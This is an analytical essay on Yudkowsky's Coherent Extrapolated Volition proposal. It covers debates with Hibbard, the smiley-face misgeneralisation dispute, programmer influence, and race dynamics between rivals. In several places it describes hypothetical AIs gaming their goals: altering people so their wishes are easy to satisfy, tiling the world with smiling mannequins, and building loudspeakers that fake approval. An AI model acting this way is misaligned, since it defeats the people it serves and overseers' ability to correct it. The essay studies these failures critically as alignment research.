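Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, the process that the programmers set running first. He hoped to make it good enough to work out what method of extrapolation people would want instead. It might then work out what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, or simply write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". That code might not extrapolate anyone's wishes, since humanity might prefer a legislature, a constitution or a god.

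The first version therefore needs to be satisfactory, but not the best possible. Yudkowsky compared it to a seed AI, which need not start out superintelligent. Programmers could adjust it for years, and it could make obvious improvements to itself before trying to rewrite itself completely. But it would still need a precise definition, and it would have to handle extremely complex questions before anyone could use it to find something better.

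On the SL4 list in June 2004, Michael Roy Ames suggested that the AI would consult the collective volition as data about what people want. Yudkowsky disagreed, because an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's wishes could alter people so that their wishes were easy to satisfy, as the AI in his second dialogue of 2001 planned to do to its programmer. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. Such an AI would have no reason to make people easier to please, unless they would choose that for themselves. It would decide whether to replace its own code in the same way.

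In the same message, Yudkowsky stressed the word "decide" because it covers more than "want". People do not act as if they scored outcomes on a single scale. Some of their choices are about how to choose, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for one that is good enough. An AI that only copied people's wants would have to make such choices for them. He did not yet know how to define the idea formally.

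### The revision two days later

Two days later, Yudkowsky added a note that distinguished CEV as a first process from CEV as a "Nice Place to Live". As a place to live, CEV might choose background rules that work like laws of nature and leave the details of people's lives alone. One such rule today is that people grow old, weaken and die. The new rules should be few enough for everyone to learn and clear enough for people to predict what will happen.

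He decided that such rules did not belong in the first process. They are complicated, which makes them hard to build, and they are guesses that may be wrong. They matter only if people want to live in that kind of world, and if people do, a decent first process could work them out. They would also be harder to remove later than to add.

This reasoning also applied to the rules about coherence and influence. Suppose the first process could change its own rules only by a compromise among everyone's wishes. If people would rather not have that requirement, they would still have to compromise on how to remove it. Yudkowsky now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the whole process, and he made the coherence rules optional. The first process could still include them if they did not make it too hard to change.

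The revision removes the danger that the programmers' first attempt might become almost permanent under the original rules, but it increases the risk of a bold mistake. The main protection against such a mistake was the rule that made the AI slow to say "yes", and replacing the whole process is about the boldest change it could approve. Yudkowsky did not say how strong a win must be to count as sufficiently strong. He left the older passages in the paper to show that he was still working on these questions, so readers find the cautious rules explained in detail before learning that they may not apply.

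### When it stops

If CEV works, it ends by handing control to whatever people's extrapolated volitions choose, though a Last Judge might first have to approve the outcome. If those volitions are against having an AI act on them, the AI replaces itself with something else or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky thought the same should happen if the AI successfully predicts people and finds that they would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them.

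CEV does not fail if people's extrapolated wishes disagree on some matters. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" meant the AI should act only on the parts of those wishes that agree, and keep options open elsewhere. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone wants to avoid that, but leave pizza toppings alone, because people differ about them.

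The AI might also find no coherent wishes about anything. Yudkowsky insisted that it must then fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer, because "humanity doesn't want anything in this sense" is a possible answer to the question it was built to investigate. He allowed the programmers to include more than one reasonable definition of "want", but the AI should try only a few, look only for coherence, and accept the first adequate result instead of searching for the best. A Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense. For example, the AI might vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders for its calculations. If neither order worked, it would stop.

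The number of attempts matters because a bad method can eventually pass a test by luck. Arbital warns that if a project had to try a dozen definitions before one passed, that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws the test didn't reveal.

Hibbard asked what a safe shutdown would achieve while other people could still build a superintelligence by other methods. The shutdown would protect people from Yudkowsky's AI but not from anyone else's. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky in particular, since he expected careless projects to wipe out humanity.

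### Would people's wishes agree?

Yudkowsky saw "nonobvious reasons" to expect some agreement. He expected hatreds to cancel out and love to add up, much as selfish preferences would cancel out and altruistic ones add up in his 2001 design. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. He compared wishes like theirs, which reinforce each other, to the photons in a laser.

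He also expected extrapolation to remove several causes of disagreement. People may disagree because they believe different things about simple facts, or because some have found poor solutions to a problem. They may also be acting on impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wished they were, or on desires they would not want the AI to count.

All of these can cause disagreement, but removing them can also destroy agreement. Suppose two neighbours oppose a dam, one because she thinks it will kill the fish and the other because he thinks it will flood the village. If they learn that it will kill the fish but not flood the village, they no longer agree. Reflection can likewise divide people who share a custom they have never thought about. The list therefore shows that extrapolation could bring people closer together, but not that it would on balance.

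Hibbard argued that a prediction covers a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them, however powerful the AI is. Goertzel considered the possibility that minds which keep learning end up in one of a small number of states, and that the same person could end up in different states depending on the environment. The AI could then choose the state that most people would reach, averaged over all the environments that seem plausible. Goertzel was not at all comfortable with this. The result would also depend on who decided which environments were plausible.

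Yudkowsky answered such doubts by requiring less of the prediction. The AI does not need to know what each person would want or identify one definite future. It might, for example, be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposal. He thought that might be enough for what he called emergency first aid, measures so obviously necessary that most people's possible future selves would support them. He guessed that the AI should stop there and leave the rest of humanity's work to people.

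This is a good reply to Hibbard's claim that nothing would converge, because wishes that vary from one future to another can still overlap on a few urgent matters. It works less well for the initial dynamic's task of choosing the code that will replace CEV. Most people may want rescue from a disaster, but they may still want very different successors to CEV.

### Earlier definitions of a person's good

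For more than a century, philosophers had defined what is good for a person as what that person would want with better information. Yudkowsky cites none of them in the 2004 paper. He credits Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora* with starting him thinking along these lines.

crazy88 and a co-author set out the parallels in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him. John Rawls (1971) added careful reflection on what carrying out each plan would be like. John Harsanyi (1982) required full information, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a suitable state of mind. Peter Railton (1986) looked to what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. Railton's version deals with a problem about cinema times.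 A woman who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and would have no wish to look. She would still advise her uninformed self to do so. Rosati (1995) accordingly called such theories "Ideal Advisor" views.

Loeb (1995) traced these theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected to what moves that person and that motives based on full information are better than those based on mistakes. The example of Fred's boxes relies on both. CEV goes further than these theories by combining the wishes of a whole population and allowing the result to change the method itself. It also has a different purpose. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, the philosophers wanted to define what is good for a person, so their definitions have to give the right answer in every case. CEV is a way for an AI to find out what people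 value, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

That difference does not answer every objection to the older theories. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to judge another fairly. She could live each in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But by then she might see those lives quite differently from how she saw them at the time, or the experience might drive her mad. crazy88 and the co-author suggested instead modelling many versions of the same person, each with a different history, and letting them vote and trade with one another. No version would have lived every life, so each might misjudge some. The suggestion also seems to require fairly accurate simulations of people, and the simulations might have moral rights.

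### Models that might be people

Readers of the 2004 paper often asked what would happen if an AI could predict people only by simulating them in enough detail to create a person. Yudkowsky replied that he could imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new ones in his head. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, but the AI might still predict a whole population well enough for first aid.

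He was less confident about how such a ban would affect the answers, and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." He thought it might bias them systematically or stop the extrapolation from getting started.

Yudkowsky later took the danger more seriously. In *Nonperson Predicates*, he wrote that the most accurate model of a human being may well be a person itself. Such a model would say that it was conscious for much the same reason that he does. He thought any sufficiently powerful mind would probably create people in this way whenever it tried to model a human as accurately as possible, unless something made it avoid doing so. An AI that used such models to find out what people want, and then discarded them, might therefore be killing people. In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he admitted that he still had no good idea how to avoid this. He compared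 it to accurately modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

CEV cannot easily leave the question of which simulations are conscious to humankind's extrapolated volition. To find out what people would decide, the AI has to model them thinking about it, and it needs a rule about conscious models before it begins. Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that a ban on such models might prevent the AI from extrapolating what people would decide about this question.

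## The first problem: programmers imposing their own morality

Most of the proposals for AI morality that Yudkowsky knew of in 2004 had programmers decide what was right and build it in. He mocked these as the "Four Great Moral Principles" or the "Ten Commandments", and grouped Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with them. He objected that a short list leaves out most of what people value, so an AI that followed it perfectly would still do terrible things. He also argued that programmers have no right to a larger say in humanity's future than anyone else, an objection that would apply even to a good list.

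### What a short list leaves out

Under Asimov's laws, a robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. These rules sound adequate because a human reader fills in the rest. Someone told to keep children from harm already knows not to lock them in a padded room. Yudkowsky thought that people who write such lists imagine how an attentive human student would respond and assume that an AI would respond the same way. But the student shares hundreds of drives with the teacher, so familiar that neither notices them, while an AI has only what somebody has built into it.

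He illustrated the loss with a utility function. Suppose that people have 245 drives and that each adds something to the value of a future x:

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x)

The programmers copy the first ten terms into the AI as V1 to V10. Their copies are rough, so V1 will sometimes differ from U1. The bigger problem is that the AI has nothing in place of the other 235 terms, U11 to U245.

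Suppose U1 is safety, U11 is liberty, and people value nothing else. A free future scores 8 for safety and 9 for liberty, while a closely supervised one scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty. People prefer the free future by 17 to 10. An AI with a perfect copy of U1 and no copy of U11 prefers the supervised future by 10 to 8. Copying U1 more accurately would not help, and the AI would make the same choice for a much smaller gain in safety, because it places no value on liberty. Yudkowsky's example of such a world came from "With Folded Hands", a science-fiction story by Jack Williamson in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but do not care about liberty.

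For everyday choices, it is plausible that human drives tend to be satisfied together, since safe people are often free and healthy too, and that ten well-chosen terms could therefore stand in for the rest. This is much less plausible for a superintelligence, which could create conditions nobody has ever lived in, including ones where people are perfectly safe but have no liberty.

Yudkowsky thought the world of "With Folded Hands" was an unlikely outcome, because anyone careless enough to rely on a list would probably also get the technical work wrong. List-makers usually want to give the AI ten moral statements without the emotions that lead people to interpret them sensibly. An AI told to pay attention to social entities might fill the solar system with tiny agents pushing billiard balls. The example of the 245 drives therefore shows what would go wrong if programmers had solved every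 other problem.

### Hibbard's machines that love people

Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also objected to governing machines by a list of laws. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he argued that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in the laws governing its behaviour. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

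Hibbard proposed that programmers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as the values that guide their learning, so that human happiness would encourage a behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Finally, the machines would learn to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions as values too. Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number such as an average, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

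In December 2002, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard on the SL4 list what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how Hibbard's design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors. The following May, Yudkowsky added that a drug could fulfill such an AI's goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. The 2004 paper makes the same point with smiley faces. It names nobody, but Hibbard took it as an attack on proposals such as his.

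Hibbard had already told Yudkowsky that simple values grow richer as a mind learns. A baby first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and later comes to value much more about her. An intelligent machine, he argued, would similarly learn that lasting happiness depends on things like family, freedom and meaningful work. Hibbard himself loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

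This is a serious reply to the argument about lists, because it explains how an AI could start with one value and come to protect many others. However, the AI would protect them only as means to happiness. If it found a way to keep people happy without liberty, it would no longer have a reason to preserve their liberty.

### The argument over smiley faces

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when a draft chapter by Yudkowsky for *Global Catastrophic Risks* quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure. Hibbard complained that the chapter confused his idea with a crude neural network he had never suggested. It also ignored a 2004 revision, in which the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. He then told Yudkowsky that he rejected hard-wired recognition, and he set conditions for a fair test of his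 approach. For example, the machine should recognise emotions as well as any human, and should count dead people as extremely unhappy so that it would never gain by killing anyone.

Hibbard's main objection, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

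Yudkowsky answered that the AI could easily tell smiling humans from microscopic smileys, but might still put them in the same category. Suppose its trainers show it three human smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones. Both "smiling humans" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. Years later, the AI becomes powerful enough to make microscopic smileys. It can see that they are not people, but nothing about a smiley shows which rule its trainers had in mind. More intelligence does not help, because the missing information is about the trainers. Yudkowsky added that this line of thought leads to CEV if one also asks how the trainers would have labelled the pictures had they known more or thought faster.

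Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that people broadly agree on how to classify things (nobody thinks a microscopic smiley is a human being), and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do the same. Hibbard's revised design supplies some of the missing information by making human agreement the standard. But the machine would then be rewarded for producing agreement by any means it could, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that it might make tiny loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

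In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky had accused him of. He now accepted that the AI would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and he considered the smiley-face argument moot. The AI could alter people in this way even if it recognised human happiness perfectly. Hibbard remained more hopeful than Yudkowsky about teaching values to machines. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argued that people learn what others value through long, close contact, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same.

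In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky promises that the rules will change if people scream. Hibbard asked how CEV would recognise a scream if other people's systems could not recognise a smile. Yudkowsky was probably using "scream" loosely, to mean a rejection that the AI predicts from its model of someone's mind. But a programmer still has to define what counts as a rejection or a wish, and an AI could misclassify wishes just as it could misclassify smiles. The 2004 paper does not show that CEV would be less prone to this error.

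### Reading the values from people

If programmers could solve that technical problem, CEV would be a strong answer to the complaint about short lists. The AI would start from models of human minds, which would already include all 245 drives, so the programmers would not have to list the drives or even know that they exist. Liberty would count because people care about it, whether or not it made them happy.

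Yudkowsky objected to programmers imposing even those moral judgements that seem safe. For example, someone might want the AI to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Yudkowsky asked how that person had decided that compassion was good and hatred was not. The ability to make this judgement is part of a human mind, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate that ability instead of accepting the programmers' conclusions.

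Yudkowsky thought CEV also accommodated people who believed in one particular morality. If an argument for that morality would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, it would convince the extrapolated people, and CEV would adopt the morality on the next round. He did not expect this to happen. His reply should satisfy people who think a wiser humanity would accept their principles, but not those who think their principles are right even if humanity would never accept them.

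### One vote each

The objection to the programmers' authority would apply even if they copied all 245 of their own drives perfectly, because the AI would serve the people who happened to build it. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Under CEV their wishes count as much as everyone else's, so a team of ten would count as ten people among the six billion alive in 2004.

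Samantha Atkins asked whether a few exceptional people might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need a standard of wisdom to find them, and that programmers who supplied their own would be "taking over the world by proxy". He added that even the best people might not be good enough. The AI would then have to extrapolate them further, and he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first process for much the same reason.

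Hibbard also wanted to keep a small group from choosing the AI's values, but he worried more about the companies and governments that would own the largest computers. In a draft regulation he sent to Yudkowsky in May 2003, any sufficiently powerful learning machine would have to start with human happiness as its only value, and elected governments would enforce the rule. His approach lets voters reject the value before anyone builds the machine, whereas CEV counts everyone equally only after the programmers have decided how to work out what people want.

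### Choosing the procedure

That decision can change the result. In the earlier example, a small minority could block a lukewarm majority because the AI weighed strength of feeling. If the programmers told it to count only the number of people on each side, the majority would win. Both procedures treat the programmers like everyone else, but the programmers still decide the outcome by choosing which one the AI uses.

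Yudkowsky conceded the point, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he accepted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable results. But he did not think this made the programmers tyrants, because a bird chirping outside their window might also change the course of history. *Diaspora*, the novel that started him thinking about extrapolated volition, might have as much influence as anything the programmers did on purpose.

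Yudkowsky joked about people fighting over the program's random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off its random choices. One seed might make you the ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which. He offered to choose the seed by rolling thirteen six-sided dice, which can fall in about 13 billion ways, and then auction the dice on eBay. Nobody would gain control this way, even though the roll might decide a great deal.

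The comparison works for random seeds, but less well for the procedure. A programmer in a small, passionate movement can guess, without running the AI, that giving weight to strength of feeling will help her side. Yudkowsky relied on professional ethics to prevent this. He expected the programmers to treat the job as an absurd responsibility and do their best not to be jerks. That is reasonable advice, but it does not stop a programmer who ignores it.

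### An off switch but no steering wheel

The temptation for programmers to impose their own morality grows once they can see what the AI is going to do. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out adjusting a running CEV, which he said would amount to taking over the world. The programmers could refuse to start it, or stop it at any time before the final decision to set it irrevocably in motion. They could vote on this as a team or leave it to a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky considered stopping acceptable because it would leave humanity no worse off.

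If the programmers did stop it, he suggested they could try extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. But he said that searching through acceptable methods for one that especially suited the programmers would be like gerrymandering, or drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. He would allow "at least three tries", but added that anyone who needed more than three was incompetent, even if they saved the human species.

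He put the resulting influence at 1.6 bits. A choice between two options carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries log2 n bits. A choice among three options therefore carries about 1.585 bits, and a choice among sixteen, which he told programmers to be extremely reluctant to make, carries 4 bits.

The limit does make cheating harder. Suppose one acceptable method in ten leads to a future that a programmer secretly favours, and she can see each result before deciding whether to keep it. Her chance of finding such a method is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9^3) with three independent tries and 81 per cent with sixteen.

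But the programmers' total influence is greater than 1.6 bits. If they can also reject all three methods and give up, they have four options, or 2 bits. More importantly, the figure leaves out the choices they made in coming up with the three methods. A team that picks its first design from a thousand possibilities has already made a choice of about 10 bits, although it may have little idea where that choice will lead. The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake, since a single bit can decide whether CEV runs at all.

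Yudkowsky wrote that if people were going to tamper with CEV to make it come out "right", they might as well abandon it. But the suggested second and third tries would give the programmers' own morality more influence than the first, because pushing towards altruism and deciding who counts as unusually nice are both moral choices by the programmers.

### Who supplied the moral input in 2001

In 2001, Yudkowsky was already trying to keep programmers from imposing their views, and he hoped that any competent team would end up with the same AI. But that AI would get its first evidence about right and wrong from its programmers and learn its morality from them before becoming independent.

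Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, saw a loophole in the 2001 design, which relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" but left their meaning to the programmers or to the AI. A wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. The AI would also need to become superintelligent before it could separate the traits that all humans share from the programmers' personal ones, and until then it would learn from whatever values the programmers had given it. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. He thought a young AI should not be acting in the real world, but if it had to, he would trust a programmer's judgement over the AI's.

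In 2004 Yudkowsky changed the source of the AI's moral input to models of everyone alive, so the programmers' opinions would count only as those of a few people among billions. The programmers would instead define what it means to know more, think faster and grow up together, and decide how to combine the results. Hibbard acknowledged that the new theory no longer depended on undefined words like "good", but objected that it did not specify which values would guide the AI while it grew into a superintelligence.

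The programmers would still teach the AI and answer its calls for help early in its development. But a programmer with a mistaken view about, say, punishment would no longer pass it on by telling the AI what is right. She could still pass it on by accident if she assumed that anyone well informed would share it and defined "knew more" to fit that assumption.

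## The second problem: people fighting over the AI's values

People who don't program the AI still have a stake in its goal. If the first superintelligence were as powerful as Yudkowsky expected, and its goal as hard to change, a government, church or political movement that lost the contest over that goal could not reverse the loss at the next election or by building a rival system later. Each group would therefore have a reason to get its own values into the first AI and to stop anyone else from finishing first, whether by racing, sabotage or war.

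In 2001, Yudkowsky hoped that every competent team would build the same Friendly AI, leaving people little to fight over. By 2004 he no longer expected this, so he needed another way to discourage fighting. One of his aims for CEV was to avoid giving living people a motive to fight over the process the AI would start with. CEV would not stop someone who wants to rule the world, but it might remove a reason for everyone else to fight the people building the AI.

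### Why terrorists worried him less than researchers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which for the people living there would be no different from filling it with tiny smiley faces. He said he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who were far more likely to build an AI first.

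This ranking follows from his view that the technical problem is the hardest. If a group cannot make an AI pursue the goal it intended, it gains nothing by winning a fight over the AI's values. He also distrusted the appeal of the question. He thought that arguing about politics feels like progress because human minds evolved for life in a tribe of two hundred people.

But a contest over values makes technical failure more likely, even if everyone involved means well, because a team that fears a rival will finish first has a reason to skip tests. The contest therefore matters more than Yudkowsky's ranking suggests.

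### Advice that an enemy could accept

To look for a starting point that enemies could share, Yudkowsky imagined some extraordinary al-Qaeda programmers. They are able to solve the technical side of Friendly AI. They keep al-Qaeda's morality, and would reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men. But they know that they are not wise, and they are afraid of ruining a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies. Their reasoning, and his, goes like this:

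1. The terrorists may be making basic mistakes that they cannot see, so they want advice that would rescue even someone who is badly wrong.
2. They imagine an atheist American Jew, who stands for Yudkowsky himself, writing a superintelligence. They ask what they should tell him so that even he does not ruin the future of Islam, and they agree to follow the same advice.
3. One of them suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. The others object that he would never agree, and that he might misinterpret it.
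4. The advice must therefore be something he could accept. The best argument they can offer him is that he would want them to follow it too.
5. They tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate his own volition in the way that CEV would.
6. They still fear that his errors would affect the result, so they want him to include other people. Since they cannot tell him to include only Muslims, they tell him to include everyone.
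7. Yudkowsky follows the advice that he would give to them. Both sides end up extrapolating the whole of humanity.

The terrorists keep their faith and accept the procedure because they expect it to favour them. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would ask Yudkowsky to extrapolate people to a medium distance, far enough, they think, for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Neither side would know what to recommend about more distant wishes, so both would leave that decision to people's medium-distance selves.

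Extrapolating everyone's volition is one proposal that two cautious enemies could sincerely make to each other and accept, but the thought experiment does not show that it is the only one. They might also agree that nobody should build a superintelligence, or that each community should govern itself.

### Dennis and the deleted name

Some critics object that people also disagree about what is fair. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world, and calls CEV unfair because it does not give it to him. Yudkowsky asked whether the critic, who is not Dennis, wants the programmers to listen to Dennis. She might prefer to own the world herself, but Yudkowsky would delete her name from any advice before he looked at it. Even a completely selfish adviser would then do best to tell him to ignore all such claims, since otherwise the world would go to somebody else.

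He added that he had never heard anyone make this objection on their own behalf. Anyone who did would have to propose a concrete alternative and then answer other people's objections to it.

The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. But Yudkowsky's advisers know who they are and only have to avoid using their names. One of them could recommend giving the world to whoever owns the largest collection of Bolivian stamps, knowing that she owns it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky would have to delete disguised descriptions as well as names, and recognising them takes judgement.

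This argument gives everyone else a reason not to support Dennis, but it gives him no reason to change his mind. If he is writing the AI himself, he does not need their support.

### When sharing beats fighting

A purely self-interested group should accept a shared procedure if it values that procedure more than its chances in a race for control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong rivals each value their own victory at 100, the other's victory at 0 and a shared procedure such as CEV at 70. A race between them carries a 20 per cent risk of ruin, which is also worth 0. Each has an even chance of winning if they avoid ruin, so racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 to each of them, and both should prefer the shared procedure at 70.

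A rival that is 90 per cent sure of winning expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 from a race, so it prefers to race. The argument fails for any rival that puts its chance of winning above 87.5 per cent. It also fails if both rivals are overconfident, because each may expect 72 from a race that is really worth 40.

The stronger rival's decision depends heavily on how bad it thinks ruin would be. If it values ruin at −10 instead of 0, it expects 72 − 2 = 70 from racing, the same as from sharing. At −100, it expects only 52 from racing and should share. A leader that fears extinction much more than defeat may therefore cooperate even though it is ahead.

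Equal rivals may still fail to cooperate if one of them can cheat. Suppose one keeps to the agreement while the other races in secret, is certain to finish first and runs the same risk of ruin. The cheat expects 80, and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Yudkowsky wrote that a "determined altruist" can always find a way to cooperate in such a dilemma. That may be true of two altruists who trust each other, but these rivals care only about their own aims.

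Recent work on competition between states gives some support to both the hope and the worry. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, modelled two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly equal and fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. If they think losing control of the AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less they need to fear catastrophe to do so. An AI that served everyone would reduce that advantage, so a believable promise to build one might make racing less attractive, although the paper did not model such a promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a smaller share of a much richer world could be worth more to a state than what it should expect from competing,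 but that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI rapidly speeds up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and those that put power first to gain influence at the expense of those that do not.

### Who is left to agree

Yudkowsky asked whether projects would still have anything to fight over if one excluded those run by someone like Dennis and those without the moral caution to suspect that they might be wrong. He answered, "I honestly don't know." He knew of at most one existing project with enough moral caution, so he had no real case to examine. He guessed that two such projects would agree that they did not know whether they had anything to fight over. As long as they did not know, they could agree not to care.

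The argument therefore first sets aside the people most likely to start a fight. It then covers those who already doubt themselves and would rather not give others a reason to fight.

Even among these people, agreement depends on not knowing the result. If the terrorists are 80 per cent confident that extrapolated humanity will accept Islam, and Yudkowsky is 80 per cent confident that it will not, both can accept the procedure, but one of them must be wrong. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty when he considered letting a Last Judge look at the predicted outcome. He would advise the terrorists to set up many safeguards, because he did not want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist. He wanted them to go on imagining that Islam would triumph, so that they would not be tempted to interfere. Checking the outcome may be necessary for safety, but it could give people a reason to fight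 again.

Some groups can guess the result in advance. A religious movement that relies on revelation, and believes that clever arguments lead people astray, might expect "knew more" and "thought faster" to count against it. Other groups may fear being in the outvoted minority of Yudkowsky's 80/20 example. If such a group values the shared procedure at 30 and an even fight at 40, it will prefer to fight.

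One reply is that the AI also extrapolates the movement's own members, so if their faith disappears in the extrapolation, it is because they would have given it up themselves. But this will reassure them only if they trust the judgment of their better-informed selves, and members of a movement that distrusts clever arguments may not.

A more practical reply is that CEV acts only where people's wishes cohere, so it might let the movement live as it likes. This should satisfy a group that wants to be left alone, but not one that wants everyone to obey its law. *A Problem with the Most Recently Published Version of CEV* suggests a rule that would add some protection. The AI would count a preference about a particular person only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being, or if that person approved of counting it. This would exclude plain hatred, but it might allow a zealot's wish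 to convert his neighbours for their own good.

### The later fairness argument

Arbital later defended CEV by appealing to what people could justify to one another. It takes up a complaint like the one about Dennis, that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes still decides the outcome, so all talk of fairness is sophistry. It replies that someone who therefore declares himself God-Emperor of the Universe is being a jerk, and that he could instead look for "the least jerky thing" to do. If he gave everyone a lair inside a volcano because he likes them, he would not be selfish, but he would be a jerk to anyone who didn't want one. If the AI did whatever people said, they would hurt themselves with foolish wishes. If it extrapolated only his friends' volitions, he would be a jerk to everyone else. Extrapolating everyone's volitions, and acting on what they would all predictably agree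 on, seems about the best he can do.

Arbital also explains how people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its result. Suppose one scientist thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another thinks 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and a figure in between would please neither. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence, especially if it has not yet given an answer.

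The analogy is imperfect because both scientists are asking about the same electron, whereas moral opponents may be asking different questions. Arbital concedes this and turns to a bargaining argument. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict, and Alice asks Carol to support an AI that follows only Alice's wishes. Carol has no reason to agree unless she thinks Alice's wishes are closer to her own than Bob's are, and even then she might as well ask for her own to count too. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is then a Schelling point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. People could agree to it now and set up checks to hold later developers to it.

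Unlike the al-Qaeda thought experiment, this argument does not require anyone to doubt their own morality. Alice can be certain that she is right and still be unable to persuade Carol. But she may not need to persuade everybody. If three people out of five share similar values, they can extrapolate only their own. Nations and religions have boundaries nearly as obvious as that of the human species, and a national project could include only the people inside one of them.

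### Who counts, and for how much

A reader who commented on the Arbital article doubted that equal weight for every living person was an obvious stopping point. People could also argue for including everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence.

Arbital defends the boundary partly on practical grounds. Animals do not sponsor the project and cannot get angry with it, and the dead cannot complain. If extrapolated humanity wants to include either, it can do so later. But the article also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, even though they cannot obstruct the project either. It does so because they will be present in the future and because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. The article thus uses two standards, the ability to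 cause trouble and ordinary decency, and anyone who weighs them differently may draw the line elsewhere.

The same reader pointed out that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to break away. Equal votes would give researchers, investors and regulators a reason to break away, because they would lose most of the influence they have now. In the example with unequal rivals, the stronger one expects 72 from a race and the weaker one 8. If the programmers could move value from one to the other, a procedure worth 75 to the stronger and 65 to the weaker would be better for both than fighting. But it would reward the stronger rival for being strong, which violates the equal-vote principle. So where power is unequal, the fairest procedure may not be the one that best prevents conflict.

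Even if a superintelligence made everyone rich, people who care what happens in the rest of the world would still have competing wishes. The reader accepted that enough wealth would solve the problem for people who just want happy, normal lives, since they would have no reason to mind a smaller share.

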